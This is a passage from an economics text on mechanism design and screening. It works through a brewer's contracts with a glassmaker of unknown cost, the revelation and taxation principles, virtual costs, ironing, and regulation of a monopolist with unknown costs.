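The earlier menu offers six truckloads for 24, which the glassmaker picks if his cost is below 3.5, and two for 10, which he picks if it is between 3.5 and 5. The brewer could instead ask him for his cost and promise him the option he would pick if his stated cost were true. If his cost is 3 and he says so, he delivers six truckloads for 24. If he says 4 instead, he delivers two for 10, which he could have picked from the menu but didn't want, so he has no reason to lie.

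The same replacement works for any procedure. Suppose the glassmaker sends a message, which may be a letter, a choice from a list or a series of replies, and the rules set a quantity and a payment for each message. A glassmaker with cost θ sends the message that is best for him, m(θ). The brewer now scraps these rules and asks for his cost. If he answers x, she gives him the quantity and payment that m(x) would have brought. He could have had that result under the old rules by sending m(x), but he preferred the result of m(θ). So he can't do better than answer θ, which gives him exactly what he had before. Myerson (2007) explains in *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory* that an agent who gained by lying under the new rules would have gained by lying to himself under the old ones.

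The philosopher Allan Gibbard proved an early version of the revelation principle in 1973, in work on voting. Several economists, including Myerson, then extended it independently. According to Laffont and Martimort, the name first appeared in Baron and Myerson's paper on regulation. Bourlès (2023) concludes in *Theory of incentives* that a menu therefore never needs more options than there are types.

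Few buyers ask a supplier for his cost and rely on his answer, as a direct mechanism does. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2007), in its background paper for the economics prize that Myerson shared, says that direct mechanisms are not meant to describe real institutions. Researchers use them because finding the best one is a well-defined mathematical problem, and they can then translate the solution into a more realistic arrangement.

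The proof assumes that the brewer can't reopen the deal. If she could, the glassmaker would care that answering the direct question reveals his exact cost, while taking the large order reveals only that it is below 3.5. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, this is why the principle fails under renegotiation, and it can also fail when one agent deals with several principals at once. If the glassmaker also supplied a rival brewer, an option he never took could still affect the rival's offer.

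### Posting a price list

The brewer can get the same quantities and payments without asking him anything. Guesnerie and Laffont prove that a principal can instead offer a schedule T(q), which states a payment for each quantity, and let the agent choose the quantity. Economists call this the taxation principle because an income tax works the same way.

To prove it, suppose each type does best by reporting its true cost in a direct mechanism. If some type delivers q, let T(q) be the payment that goes with it. Only one payment can go with q, because if two types delivered the same quantity for different payments, the one paid less would claim the other's cost. For every other quantity, let the payment be so low that no type would choose it. In the brewer's case, zero is low enough. The only pairs the glassmaker would consider are then the same as before, so he chooses the same one. For the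 converse, a price list is a procedure in which the message is the quantity itself, so the revelation principle turns it into a direct mechanism.

So the brewer can work out her contract as if the glassmaker would report his cost, then post the result as a price list that doesn't mention cost.

### Two possible costs, worked in full

Suppose the cost is either 2 or 4, with equal odds. The brewer needs only two options: q₂ truckloads for a payment of t₂, meant for a cost of 2, and q₄ truckloads for t₄, meant for a cost of 4. If she knew the cost, she would use the contracts already found, eight truckloads for 16 when the cost is 2 and six for 24 when it is 4, and earn 25 on average.

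When she doesn't know it, each type must do at least as well with its own option as with the other's:

t₂ − 2q₂ ≥ t₄ − 2q₄

t₄ − 4q₄ ≥ t₂ − 4q₂

These are the incentive constraints, and a menu that satisfies them is incentive compatible. Each type must also do at least as well as it would by refusing, which gives the participation constraints:

t₂ − 2q₂ ≥ 0

t₄ − 4q₄ ≥ 0

If a type is indifferent between its own option and another, the model assumes that it takes its own. Laffont and Martimort note that the principal could make the type strictly prefer its own option at a negligible cost.

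Only two of the four constraints bind, meaning that they hold as equalities in the best menu. The cheap type's participation constraint holds automatically. If the costlier type breaks even on the small order, the cheap type makes a profit on it, and his own option must be at least as profitable. The costlier type's participation constraint binds because, if he made a profit, the brewer could lower both payments by the same amount without changing how the options compare. So t₄ = 4q₄.

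The cheap type's incentive constraint binds too, because if he strictly preferred his own option, the brewer could pay him a little less for it. The small order would bring him t₄ − 2q₄ = 2q₄, so his own option must bring him the same:

t₂ = 2q₂ + 2q₄

The last constraint is that the costlier type must not gain by choosing the large order, which would earn him t₂ − 4q₂ = 2q₄ − 2q₂. This is at most zero as long as q₂ is at least q₄.

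The cheap type's rent, 2q₄, doesn't depend on the size of his own order, so the brewer orders the efficient eight truckloads from him. Raising q₄ slightly gains her 10 − q₄ − 4 per extra truckload if the cost is 4, but adds 2 per extra truckload to the rent she pays if the cost is 2. The two costs are equally likely, so she raises q₄ until 6 − q₄ = 2, which gives four truckloads. In effect, a truckload from the costlier type costs her 6, which is the 4 he spends on it plus 2 of rent for the cheap type. This sum is the costlier type's virtual cost.

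The best menu is therefore eight truckloads for 24 or four for 16. The cheap type earns 8 on either order. The costlier type earns nothing on the small order and would lose 8 on the large one. The brewer earns 24 or 16, which averages 20.

| What the brewer offers | Order if the cost is 2 | Order if the cost is 4 | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 truckloads for 16 | 8 | none | 16 |
| 6 truckloads for 24 | 6 | 6 | 18 |
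| 8 for 28 or 6 for 24 | 8 | 6 | 19 |
| 8 for 24 or 4 for 16 | 8 | 4 | 20 |
| Contract fitted to a known cost | 8 | 6 | 25 |

The brewer must leave the cheap type a profit of 8 because he can earn that much by taking the small order meant for the costlier type. Any price at which the costlier type breaks even gives the cheap type a profit of 2 on every truckload, and the brewer can't refuse him the small order because she can't tell the two types apart. To get him to choose the large order, she must let him earn at least as much from it. The costlier type can't demand a similar profit, since he would lose money by taking the order meant for the cheap type.

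The brewer can reduce this rent only by making the small order less attractive to the cheap type, so she cuts that order from six truckloads to four, even though each of the two she gives up is worth more than 4 to her. Schottmüller (2012), in *Adverse selection without single crossing*, quotes the nineteenth-century engineer Jules Dupuit on a railway company that ran open third-class carriages with wooden benches. Roofs would have cost little, but the company left them off to stop passengers who could afford the second-class fare from travelling third class.

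How far the brewer should cut the small order depends on the chance that the cost is low. Laffont and Martimort's general formula gives a small order of 5.33 truckloads if that chance is one in four. If it is three in four or more, she drops the small order and offers only eight truckloads for 16.

### A whole range of costs

We can compare two types in the same way to get the conditions for the full prior, where the cost can be anywhere from 2 to 6. Let q(θ) and t(θ) be the quantity and payment for a glassmaker who reports cost θ, and let U(θ) = t(θ) − θq(θ) be his profit, or rent, when he reports his true cost θ.

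Take any two costs a and b, with a below b. If the cheaper type claims to have cost b, he gets the other's profit plus a saving of b − a on each truckload, so truth-telling requires

U(a) ≥ U(b) + (b − a)q(b)

If the costlier type claims a, he gets the other's profit minus an extra b − a per truckload, so truth-telling also requires

U(b) ≥ U(a) − (b − a)q(a)

Put together, these give

(b − a)q(b) ≤ U(a) − U(b) ≤ (b − a)q(a)

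So q(b) can't exceed q(a). Under any incentive-compatible menu, quantity never rises with cost. This holds whatever the brewer would like to order, because the argument doesn't use her preferences.

The double inequality also determines the rents. Cut the interval from θ to 6 into many equal steps, apply the inequality to each step, and add up the results. The difference U(θ) − U(6) then lies between two sums of quantity times step length, one using the quantity at the right-hand end of each step and the other using the quantity at the left-hand end. Because quantity never rises, the two sums differ by only one step length times q(θ) − q(6). As the steps shrink, this gap vanishes and both sums approach the area under the quantity curve:

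U(θ) = U(6) + ∫_θ^6 q(s) ds

A type's rent is the costliest type's rent plus the integral of quantity over all costlier types.

These two conditions are also sufficient. Suppose that quantity never rises with cost and that rents follow the formula. A glassmaker with cost a who claims a higher cost b gets U(b) + (b − a)q(b). If he tells the truth, he gets U(b) plus the integral of q from a to b, which is at least as much because every quantity in that range is at least q(b). If he claims a lower cost, he gets the rent of that lower-cost type, minus the extra cost he bears in making that type's whole order. This extra cost is at least as large as the difference in rent, because no type between the two has a larger order. According to the MIT notes, Mirrlees first used this characterisation in his study of income tax. The conditions are stricter when the principal must also motivate effort that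 she can't see.

The rent formula makes it easy to check a menu. With six truckloads for 24 or two for 10, the quantity is 6 for costs from 2 to 3.5, 2 for costs from 3.5 to 5, and zero above. The area under this curve is 9 + 3 = 12, and a glassmaker with a cost of 2 does earn 24 − 12 = 12 on the large order. The menu of known-cost contracts failed because of its payments. Its quantities, 10 − θ, fall with cost as they should, but it left every type with zero rent, while the formula requires a rent of at least

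∫_θ^6 (10 − s) ds = (10 − θ)²/2 − 8

For a cost of 2 this comes to 24. It is also what each type earned when the brewer offered to pay V(q) − 8 for any quantity.

The formula also shortens the brewer's problem. She began with two unknown functions, quantity and payment. Once she has chosen the quantities and the costliest type's rent, every other payment follows:

t(θ) = θq(θ) + U(6) + ∫_θ^6 q(s) ds

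Rents never rise with cost, so if the costliest type is willing to accept, every type is. The principal sets the costliest type's rent, U(6), to zero and then has only the quantities left to choose.

### When the principal wants more from costlier types

The rule that quantity can't rise with cost doesn't constrain the brewer in the two-type example, because she wants less from a costlier glassmaker anyway. But suppose the costlier glassmaker makes stronger bottles, so that an extra truckload is worth 16 − q to her if the cost is 4 and 10 − q if it is 2. The efficient orders are now twelve truckloads from the costlier type and eight from the cheaper one. No payments can produce them, because any bonus that persuaded the cheaper type to stay with eight truckloads would also attract the costlier one. The brewer's best option is to offer both types the same order, nine truckloads for 36, so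 she learns nothing from the glassmaker's choice. Guesnerie and Laffont call this non-responsiveness.

The paper's example is a firm whose workers run it to maximise earnings per head. A planner would like to send more workers to more productive firms. But the more productive the firm, the more existing members lose by sharing earnings with a newcomer, so the more compensation they need for each extra worker. As a result, only allocations that send *fewer* workers to more productive firms are incentive compatible.

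### The assumption behind the two conditions

The derivation relies on the fact that, with cost θq, an additional truckload costs a glassmaker with a higher θ more, whatever the size of the order. For a general cost function C(q, θ), economists assume that marginal cost rises with θ at every quantity, which they call the single-crossing or Spence–Mirrlees condition. Under this condition, on a graph of payment against quantity, a curve through all the pairs that give one type the same profit crosses any such curve for another type at most once.

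Monotonicity depends on the Spence-Mirrlees condition. A type with cost a who takes the order q meant for a type with a higher cost b saves C(q, b) − C(q, a), and the argument above works because this saving grows with the order. The condition also lets the principal check each type against its neighbours only. Suppose the possible costs are 2, 3 and 4 per truckload, and no type gains by imitating a neighbour. The type with cost 2 then earns at least q(3) more than the type with cost 3, who earns at least q(4) more than the type with cost 4. The lowest-cost type therefore earns at least q(3) + q(4) more than the highest-cost type. Imitating the highest-cost type directly would earn him only 2q(4) more, which is no better because q(3) is at least q(4). Araujo and Moreira (2010), in *Adverse selection problems without the Spence-Mirrlees condition*, regard this reduction to comparisons between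 neighbours as the condition's main strength.

Schottmüller gives a plausible cost function that violates it:

C(q, θ) = θq + q²/θ

Here θ stands for a production method. The first term covers inputs such as energy and unskilled labour, which cost the same for every unit. The second covers skilled workers, who become harder to find as output grows. A firm with a high θ has a higher marginal cost than a firm with a low θ for small orders, but a lower one for large orders.

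Suppose the brewer faces this cost function, with θ equal to 2, 3 or 4. She offers five truckloads for 25.60, meant for θ = 2 and θ = 3, and three truckloads for 14.25, meant for θ = 4.

| Type | Profit on 5 truckloads for 25.60 | Profit on 3 truckloads for 14.25 |
|---|---|---|
| θ = 2 | 3.10 | 3.75 |
| θ = 3 | 2.27 | 2.25 |
| θ = 4 | −0.65 | 0 |

None of the three types gains by imitating a neighbour, because types 2 and 3 have the same option and types 3 and 4 each prefer their own. But type 2 prefers the order meant for type 4. The three types choose three, five and three truckloads, so quantity neither rises nor falls steadily with θ.

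Schottmüller gives an example from air travel. Business travellers will pay more than luxury travellers for the first improvements in comfort, such as a socket at the seat, but less for a fine wine list. The airline sets the gap between its economy and business fares based on what business travellers will pay for the upgrade. Luxury travellers value that upgrade less, so they may prefer economy to first class, even when nobody wants to move to the class next to their own.

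To prevent such jumps, the principal has to give the tempted type a larger rent, which changes the quantities that are best for her. With single crossing, any distortions in quantity go in the same direction for every type. Schottmüller shows that without single crossing, she may order more than the efficient amount from some types and less from others, and may also distort the most efficient type's order.

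It may also be impossible to rank types when the agent has a second unknown cost. Rochet and Stole (2003) recommend checking whether conclusions from one-dimensional models still hold in such cases before basing regulation on them.

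## Computing the best menu

Once the brewer sets the costliest type's rent to zero, the quantities determine every payment. She can then write her expected payoff in terms of the quantities alone and find the ones that maximize it.

### From rents to a virtual cost

A glassmaker with cost θ receives t(θ), which covers his cost θq(θ) and leaves him his rent U(θ). The brewer's payoff from him is the gain from trade minus that rent:

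V(q(θ)) − t(θ) = V(q(θ)) − θq(θ) − U(θ)

Averaged over the prior, this becomes

∫₂⁶ [V(q(θ)) − θq(θ)] f(θ) dθ − ∫₂⁶ U(θ) f(θ) dθ

The last term is the expected rent. Because U(θ) is itself the integral of q(s) from θ to 6, this term is a double integral, and integration by parts turns it into a single one. The density f is the derivative of F, so

∫₂⁶ U(θ) f(θ) dθ = [U(θ)F(θ)]₂⁶ − ∫₂⁶ U′(θ)F(θ) dθ

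The bracket is zero at both ends, since U(6) = 0 and F(2) = 0. The derivative U′(θ) is −q(θ), because a slightly higher cost removes a strip of height q(θ) from the area under the quantity curve. That leaves

∫₂⁶ U(θ) f(θ) dθ = ∫₂⁶ q(θ)F(θ) dθ = ∫₂⁶ [F(θ)/f(θ)] q(θ) f(θ) dθ

where the last step multiplies and divides by f so that the two integrals can be joined. The brewer's expected payoff is then

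∫₂⁶ [V(q(θ)) − (θ + F(θ)/f(θ)) q(θ)] f(θ) dθ

Ray (2012), in *Microeconomics 2*, derives the corresponding formula for a seller by switching the order of integration. For the brewer, this means multiplying each type's order by the probability of all the cheaper types, who earn a rent because of that order, instead of adding up, for each type, the orders of all costlier types.

Each type's quantity now appears in one place only, so the brewer can choose it without regard to the others. She could not do this with her original integral, but the new one already includes, in the cost of each order, the profit that cheaper types could make by taking it. For each θ she picks the q that maximises the expression in square brackets, which gives

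V′(q(θ)) = θ + F(θ)/f(θ)

or no order at all if even the first bottle is worth less to her than the right side. The right side is the virtual cost of type θ.

The brewing company with 400 towns shows where the extra term comes from. Suppose the company wants one more truckload from each glassmaker whose cost lies between 4 and 4.04. There are about four of them, and each spends about 4 on the extra truckload. But about 200 glassmakers have lower costs, and the rent of each rises by 0.04, because the area under the quantity curve grows by a strip one truckload high and 0.04 wide. The added rent totals 8, or 2 for each of the four extra truckloads, so each of those truckloads costs the company 6. The ratio F/f compares the number of cheaper glassmakers, whose rents rise, with the number who deliver the extra truckload.

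Holmstrom (2016), in *Lecture Slides*, points out that the principal's choice is the first-best choice for a hypothetical agent whose true cost equals the virtual cost. The brewer orders four truckloads from a glassmaker with a cost of 4, the same quantity she would order if she knew his cost to be 6.

### The brewer's best menu

Under the uniform prior, F(θ)/f(θ) is θ − 2, so the virtual cost is 2θ − 2. The brewer's marginal value is 10 − q. Setting the two equal gives

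q(θ) = 12 − 2θ

Before using this answer, she has to check that quantity never rises with cost, since the derivation ignored that condition. Here quantity falls steadily from eight truckloads to none. Quantity falls with cost under any regular prior, because V′ falls as the order grows, so a higher virtual cost means a smaller order. If the virtual cost fell over some range of types, the formula would produce orders that no payments could implement, and it would have to be modified.

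The rents and payments follow:

U(θ) = ∫_θ^6 (12 − 2s) ds = (6 − θ)²

t(θ) = θ(12 − 2θ) + (6 − θ)² = 36 − θ²

| Cost per truckload | Efficient order | Order in the best menu | Payment | Glassmaker's rent | Brewer's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 8 | 32 | 16 | 16 |
| 3 | 7 | 6 | 27 | 9 | 15 |
| 4 | 6 | 4 | 20 | 4 | 12 |
| 5 | 5 | 2 | 11 | 1 | 7 |
| 6 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At the best quantity, the expression in square brackets equals (12 − 2θ)²/2, so the brewer's expected payoff is

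¼ ∫₂⁶ (12 − 2θ)²/2 dθ = 32/3 ≈ 10.67

No contract of any kind can bring her more under this prior. The costs are spread evenly from 2 to 6, but the virtual costs are spread evenly from 2 to 10. She therefore expects the same amount as a brewer who could see the cost but faced costs spread evenly from 2 to 10.

Only the cheapest type, θ = 2, delivers the efficient quantity. No type has a lower cost, so F(2) is zero and a larger order from this type raises nobody's rent. Every other type delivers less than the efficient quantity, and the shortfall, θ − 2, grows with cost.

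The brewer could still get the efficient quantities from everyone by offering V(q) − 8 for any quantity, but she would earn only 8. Ray explains why a principal in this position does better to cut the orders a little. At the efficient quantity, the last bottle is worth exactly what it costs to make, so a small cut loses almost no surplus, while the rents fall in proportion to the cut. Cutting every order by a tenth of a truckload loses 0.005 of surplus on each and saves 0.2 of rent on average. Cutting every order by two truckloads loses 2 and saves 4, which raises her payoff to 10. She can raise it to 10.67 by cutting the orders of high-cost types more than those of low-cost types, because a cut in a high-cost type's order lowers the rents of more types.

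### One price list

The brewer doesn't need to ask for the cost. A glassmaker who delivers q truckloads under the best menu must have a cost of 6 − q/2, and putting this into the payment 36 − θ² gives a schedule that depends only on the quantity:

T(q) = 6q − q²/4, for q up to 8

For anything above eight truckloads she pays 32, the same as for eight. A glassmaker with cost θ who delivers q truckloads then earns

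T(q) − θq = (6 − θ)² − (q − (12 − 2θ))²/4

The right side is largest when the squared term containing q is zero, at q = 12 − 2θ, the quantity meant for a glassmaker with cost θ. With a cost of 3, he earns 9 by delivering the six truckloads meant for him and 8 by delivering either four or eight.

Once the glassmaker has agreed to q truckloads, the schedule pays him 6 − q/2 per truckload for a small addition. The brewer would choose the same price if she treated each addition as a separate deal, because the addition is worth 10 − q per truckload to her, the lowest possible cost is 2, and with a uniform prior the best posted price is halfway between the two. The glassmaker keeps adding to the order until the price falls to his cost. The separate deals can be combined into one schedule because anyone who accepts the price for a later truckload would also accept the higher price for an earlier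 one.

With a uniform prior, the best single offer, 5.33 truckloads for 24.89, is a point on the schedule T. Offering the rest of the schedule as well raises the brewer's expected payoff by 1.19. Glassmakers with costs below 3.33 then deliver more than 5.33 truckloads, and those with costs above 4.67, who would refuse the single offer, deliver small orders. The brewer does worse with glassmakers whose costs are between 3.33 and 4.67, because they deliver less than they would under the single offer.

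Ray also considers a principal who observes the quantity with an error. Suppose the brewery's clerk miscounts, and the errors average zero and have variance σ². A risk-neutral glassmaker who delivers q then expects to be paid T(q) − σ²/4. If the brewer adds σ²/4 to every payment, the glassmaker's expected payment is T(q) again, so he makes the same choice. She needs to know only the variance of the errors, provided that she applies the formula to whatever count the clerk records.

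### How the prior shapes the menu

The prior affects the quantities only through F/f. If the highest possible cost were 10 instead of 6, F/f would still be θ − 2, so the brewer would post the same schedule and order nothing from types above 6. If the highest cost were 4, the quantities would again be 12 − 2θ, but she could pay 4 less for every order, because the type that breaks even would have a cost of 4.

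Moving probability between cheap and costly types changes the orders. Suppose the density rises linearly from zero at a cost of 2, so that higher costs are more likely. Then F/f is (θ − 2)/2, and a glassmaker with a cost of 4 delivers five truckloads instead of four. The brewer has less reason to cut this glassmaker's order because she is less likely to meet a cheaper one.

Laffont and Martimort show that, with two types, the principal always gains when the low cost becomes more likely, while the agent's expected rent before he learns his cost may rise or fall. When the cost is either 2 or 4, that rent is 2.67 if the low cost has probability 1/4, and 4 if it has probability 1/2. At probability 3/4 the rent is zero, because the brewer no longer offers the high-cost agent the small order that gave the low-cost agent his rent.

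### Regulating a firm with unknown costs

Now suppose the glassmaker sells to the public, which buys 10 − p truckloads at a price of p. V(q) is what q truckloads are worth to consumers, and t is the total the firm receives from customers and any subsidy. The regulator in Baron and Myerson's model gives consumers' gains full weight and the firm's profit a weight α between 0 and 1. Armstrong and Sappington suggest that α might be below 1 because shareholders may be richer than consumers or live outside the regulator's jurisdiction.

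The regulator's payoff from a firm with cost θ is

V(q) − t + αU = V(q) − θq − (1 − α)U

A pound of rent costs the regulator only 1 − α pounds, since he recovers the rest through his concern for the firm. The integration by parts works as before, with F/f multiplied by 1 − α. Consumers buy until the last bottle is worth its price, so V′(q) is the price, and the best price is

p(θ) = θ + (1 − α)F(θ)/f(θ)

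Saglam (2014), in *Research and Development of an Optimally Regulated Monopolist with Unknown Costs*, sets out the rest of the policy. The firm reports its cost, and the regulator's rules determine whether it may sell, at what price, how much and with what subsidy. It may sell if the consumer surplus at the regulated price covers its fixed cost. The subsidy covers any shortfall of revenue below its costs, plus the rent that gives it a reason to report honestly. If its revenue exceeds its costs plus its rent, the firm pays a tax instead.

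| Weight on profit, α | Price if the cost is 4 | Truckloads sold if the cost is 4 | Subsidy if the cost is 4 | Consumers' expected gain | Firm's expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 4 | −4 | 10.67 | 5.33 |
| ½ | 5 | 5 | 2 | 10 | 8 |
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 10 | 8 | 10.67 |

When α = 0, the regulator solves the same problem as the brewer. The firm sells four truckloads for 24 and pays a tax of 4, which leaves it with the 20 that the brewer would have paid. As α rises, the markup shrinks and the quantities approach the efficient ones. At α = 1, the price equals the cost for every type. Consumers, who pay for the subsidy, are worse off than at α = 0, but the firm gains twice what they lose.

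The last row is close to Loeb and Magat's 1979 proposal to let a monopolist choose its own price and pay it the entire consumer surplus as a subsidy. The firm then maximises its profit plus the consumer surplus, which is the total gain from trade, so it sets its price equal to marginal cost, as Armstrong and Sappington note. A firm with a cost of 4 would charge 4 and receive a subsidy of 18, and consumers would get nothing. Under Baron and Myerson's policy at α = 1, the prices are the same but consumers keep 8, because the costliest type earns no rent. The regulator could get the same result from Loeb and Magat's scheme by charging the firm a fixed fee of 8.

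Loeb and Magat's regulator has to know what consumers will pay, but he doesn't need a prior over costs. A regulator with α below 1 needs one because his markup depends on F/f. Saglam reports that critics of the Bayesian approach see this as a weakness, since nobody can hold a regulator to account for beliefs that only he knows. Koray and Saglam showed that a regulator who is not benevolent could misstate his beliefs to extract money from the firm or from consumers.

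The best policy also depends on whether the regulator can pay a subsidy. Amador and Bagwell analyse the same model without transfers and give conditions under which the regulator should cap the price. Depending on the conditions, the best cap may let every type operate or exclude those with the highest costs.

A costly tax system has much the same effect as a low weight on profit. Suppose the regulator values the firm's profit fully, but each pound of subsidy costs the public 1 + Λ pounds. His payoff is V(q) − (1 + Λ)θq − ΛU, and Ray's notes derive the rule

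V′(q) = (1 + Λ)θ + ΛF(θ)/f(θ)

At Λ = 0.3, a glassmaker with a cost of 4 delivers 4.2 truckloads, compared with the 4.8 he would deliver if the regulator knew the cost.

### When the firm can lower its cost

Saglam uses Baron and Myerson's policy to ask whether a regulated firm would invest in cheaper production before the regulator sets the terms. The answer depends on whether the regulator can see the investment. Suppose a glassmaker with a cost of 4 can rebuild his furnace and bring his cost down to 3. If the brewer doesn't know about it, she posts the same schedule as before, and his rent rises from 4 to 9. If she sees the new furnace and knows that it lowers any glassmaker's cost by 1, her prior becomes uniform on [1,5]. Her best order is then 11 − 2θ truckloads, and his rent rises only to 6.

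Saglam finds that, under some assumptions about the regulator's beliefs and the cost of research, the firm always does more research when the regulator can't observe it. If the regulator gives profit enough weight, a regulated firm whose research is unobserved does more than an unregulated monopolist would.

### Consumers who differ

Baron and Myerson's regulator adds up consumer surplus regardless of who receives it. *Inequality-Aware Regulation* (Mäkimattila, 2026) studies a firm that sells several qualities to consumers who differ in what they will pay, and a regulator who cares more about those who will pay least. The firm knows its cost per unit of quality, but the regulator has only a prior over it, and neither can see what an individual consumer is willing to pay.

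The virtual cost is still the firm's cost plus (1 − α)F/f, but α is now the weight on profit divided by the average weight on consumers. The regulator also values quality for a given consumer at less than that consumer would pay, because a better basic product gives richer consumers a better alternative to the expensive products and so limits what the firm can charge them. He sets basic quality where the adjusted value of a little more of it equals the virtual cost, except where he gives a range of consumers the same product. If he weights all consumers equally, he values quality at what each consumer would pay and adjusts only the cost.

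In Mäkimattila's main model, the regulator can require the firm to offer certain products at certain prices but can't stop it from offering others. The best policy is to require affordable basic products and let the firm design and price the premium ones. If the regulator cares enough about poorer consumers, it needs to require only one basic product. The regulator offers the firm a choice of such requirements, and firms with lower costs choose the ones with higher basic quality. Under New York's Affordable Broadband Act, which has a similar structure, a provider can offer either a slower basic service under a lower price cap or a faster one under a higher cap, and may price its faster services more freely.

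Under this policy, the firm chooses premium quality using its actual cost. If the regulator could also ban products he hadn't approved, he would use the firm's virtual cost to set premium quality. Suppose the firm's cost is uniform between 0.9 and 2.2, the regulator gives profit no weight, and a consumer with type θ values quality q at θ√(2q), with θ at most 2. A firm with a cost of 1 would sell the consumer with θ = 2 a quality of 2, which is efficient. Its virtual cost is 1.1, so a regulator with full control would cap quality at about 1.65. The cap makes it less attractive for a lower-cost firm to claim a cost of 1. Mäkimattila finds that a regulator with this power would let every type of firm operate, whereas without it he may prefer that the highest-cost types shut down.

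## When the standard formula needs repair

The rule that sets the value of the last truckload equal to the virtual cost assumes that the brewer's prior is regular, that a glassmaker who refuses always gets zero, and that the brewer can attach any payment to any order. Without these conditions, the rule may give orders that no payments can produce, or payments that the brewer is not allowed to make.

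### When the virtual cost falls

Suppose the brewer believes that most furnaces in the region are old. Her density is 1/8 for costs between 2 and 4 and 3/8 for costs between 4 and 6. Below 4, F(θ)/f(θ) is θ − 2 as before, so the virtual cost rises to 6 at 4. There the density triples while the probability of a lower-cost type stays at 1/4, so F/f drops from 2 to 2/3 and the virtual cost from 6 to 4.67. Above 4, the virtual cost is 2θ − 10/3.

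The formula then gives an order of four truckloads for a cost just below 4 and 5.33 for a cost just above it. No payments can make the types choose these orders, because a type with a higher cost won't choose a larger order than a type with a lower cost. If the brewer set payments with the rent formula anyway, a glassmaker with a cost of 3.9 would gain about 0.09 by claiming 4.1.

Her best option is to give the types around 4 the same order, which economists call pooling. Any increase in that order applies to all of them, so she compares the value of the last truckload with the probability-weighted average of their virtual costs. This averaging is called ironing.

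She also has to decide which types to pool. Let the pool run from a to b, and let J be the average virtual cost. If the virtual cost at a were below J, she would do better to take that type out of the pool and give it a larger order. If it were above J, the types just below a would get smaller orders than the pool, which is impossible, so the pool would have to extend further down. The virtual cost must therefore equal J at a, and by the same reasoning at b:

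2a − 2 = J and 2b − 10/3 = J

J is the average if the amount by which the virtual cost exceeds it between a and 4 balances the shortfall between 4 and b:

(4 − a)²/8 = 3(b − 4)²/8

The solution is J ≈ 5.15, which pools glassmakers with costs from about 3.58 to 4.24 at an order of about 4.85 truckloads. In the company with 400 towns, about 58 glassmakers would get this order, 21 of them with costs below 4.

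The pool appears as a kink in the price list at 4.85 truckloads, where the brewer's price per additional truckload drops from 4.24 to 3.58. Everyone whose cost lies between these prices stops at that quantity. Her expected payoff is 9.32, compared with 8.67 if she had kept the price list for the uniform prior.

Guesnerie and Laffont prove that the best schedule always follows the formula except on a finite number of separate intervals, where it is flat. To find a flat piece, they slide a horizontal line up or down until the gains and losses from a small change in the shared order cancel, which happens at only one height. When the formula's schedule has two humps, they flatten each one separately if the result never runs in the forbidden direction. Otherwise, they replace both with a single flat piece.

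Without a budget, the brewer never pools the cheapest type with others. The average virtual cost of all types up to some cost b is b, and the virtual cost of type b is higher, so she would always want to take type b out of the pool and give it a smaller order. *Maximal Procurement under a Budget* (2024) proves that when a buyer's budget binds, the cheapest types all get the same contract. Suppose the brewer has the uniform prior on [2,6] but can't pay more than 24. Her best menu then offers about 5.5 truckloads for 24 to every type with a cost below about 3, and smaller orders to types with costs between about 3 and 5.75. She turns away types with higher costs because their orders would raise the payments to all cheaper types.

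### Turning some types away

Now suppose the cost is uniform on [2,8]. If the brewer knew the cost, she would buy from every type, since even a cost of 8 would leave her a gain of 2 on an order of two truckloads. But raising the top cost doesn't change her price list, so she buys nothing from types with costs above 6, who make up a third of all types. Their virtual cost exceeds the value of her first bottle. Her expected payoff is 7.11.

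She doesn't add an offer for them because she would lose more on her other suppliers than she would gain. Suppose she also agrees to buy a tenth of a truckload for 0.8, which every type would accept. She makes about 0.2 on each new supplier, or 0.065 averaged over all possible suppliers. But glassmakers with costs between 5.5 and 6 would earn more by switching to this offer from their old orders, which would cost her about 0.14. She could keep nearly all of them on their old orders by adding 0.2 to every other payment, but that would cost her about 0.13.

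Excluding these types benefits her only if she can commit not to make a second offer after a refusal. If the law required her to buy at least one truckload from any willing glassmaker, she would pay 8 for it, and her expected payoff would fall to 6.26.

With a single unknown cost, whether the principal excludes any types depends on the prior. If the cost were uniform on [2,5], the brewer would order two truckloads even from the costliest type. With several unknowns, exclusion is much more common. *When is multidimensional screening a convex program?* (2009) generalises Mark Armstrong's observation that a seller facing buyers with two or more unknown characteristics must exclude some of them.

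If a glassmaker has two unknown costs, the buyer gains by excluding some types, because only those with both costs close to the maximum barely break even. If the buyer cuts every payment by ε, it loses a share of types proportional to ε² but saves ε on each of the others, so a small enough cut always leaves the buyer better off. The theorem requires that the set of possible types has no flat side. The paper also reports a result by Deneckere and Severinov that exclusion is more often the exception when the agent has two unknowns but the product varies in only one way, as bottles do.

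### A list of possible costs

A buyer may have a short list of possible costs instead of a density. Wang (2026), in *Contracting for Information*, solves the problem for any finite number of types. In the paper, a principal buys research from someone whose cost of running experiments she doesn't know. The method needs only a cost equal to the type times some measure of work, so it also applies to truckloads:

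1. List the costs with their probabilities.
2. For each cost, add up the probabilities of all cheaper types, divide by the type's own probability, and multiply by the gap to the next cheaper cost. Add the result to the cost itself to get the virtual cost.
3. Wherever the virtual cost falls as the cost rises, average it over neighbouring types, weighted by probability, until it no longer falls.
4. Choose the best order for each averaged virtual cost.
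5. Give the costliest type no profit. Going down the list, raise each type's profit by its cost advantage over the next costlier type times that type's order.

Here is the calculation for a brewer who thinks the cost is 2, 3, 4 or 5.

| Cost | Probability | Virtual cost | After averaging | Truckloads | Payment | Glassmaker's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.3 | 2 | 2 | 8 | 26.6 | 10.6 |
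| 3 | 0.1 | 6 | 5.2 | 4.8 | 20.2 | 5.8 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 5 | 5.2 | 4.8 | 20.2 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 9 | 9 | 1 | 5 | 0 |

Her expected payoff is 15.46. One of Wang's identities gives a quick check on step 2, since it implies that the virtual costs, weighted by their probabilities, must add up to the highest cost, which is 5 here.

The proof that averaging is right compares two totals. For any orders q₃ and q₄ from the two middle types, the total based on the true virtual costs exceeds the total based on the averaged ones by

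0.1 × 0.8 × q₃ − 0.4 × 0.2 × q₄ = 0.08(q₃ − q₄)

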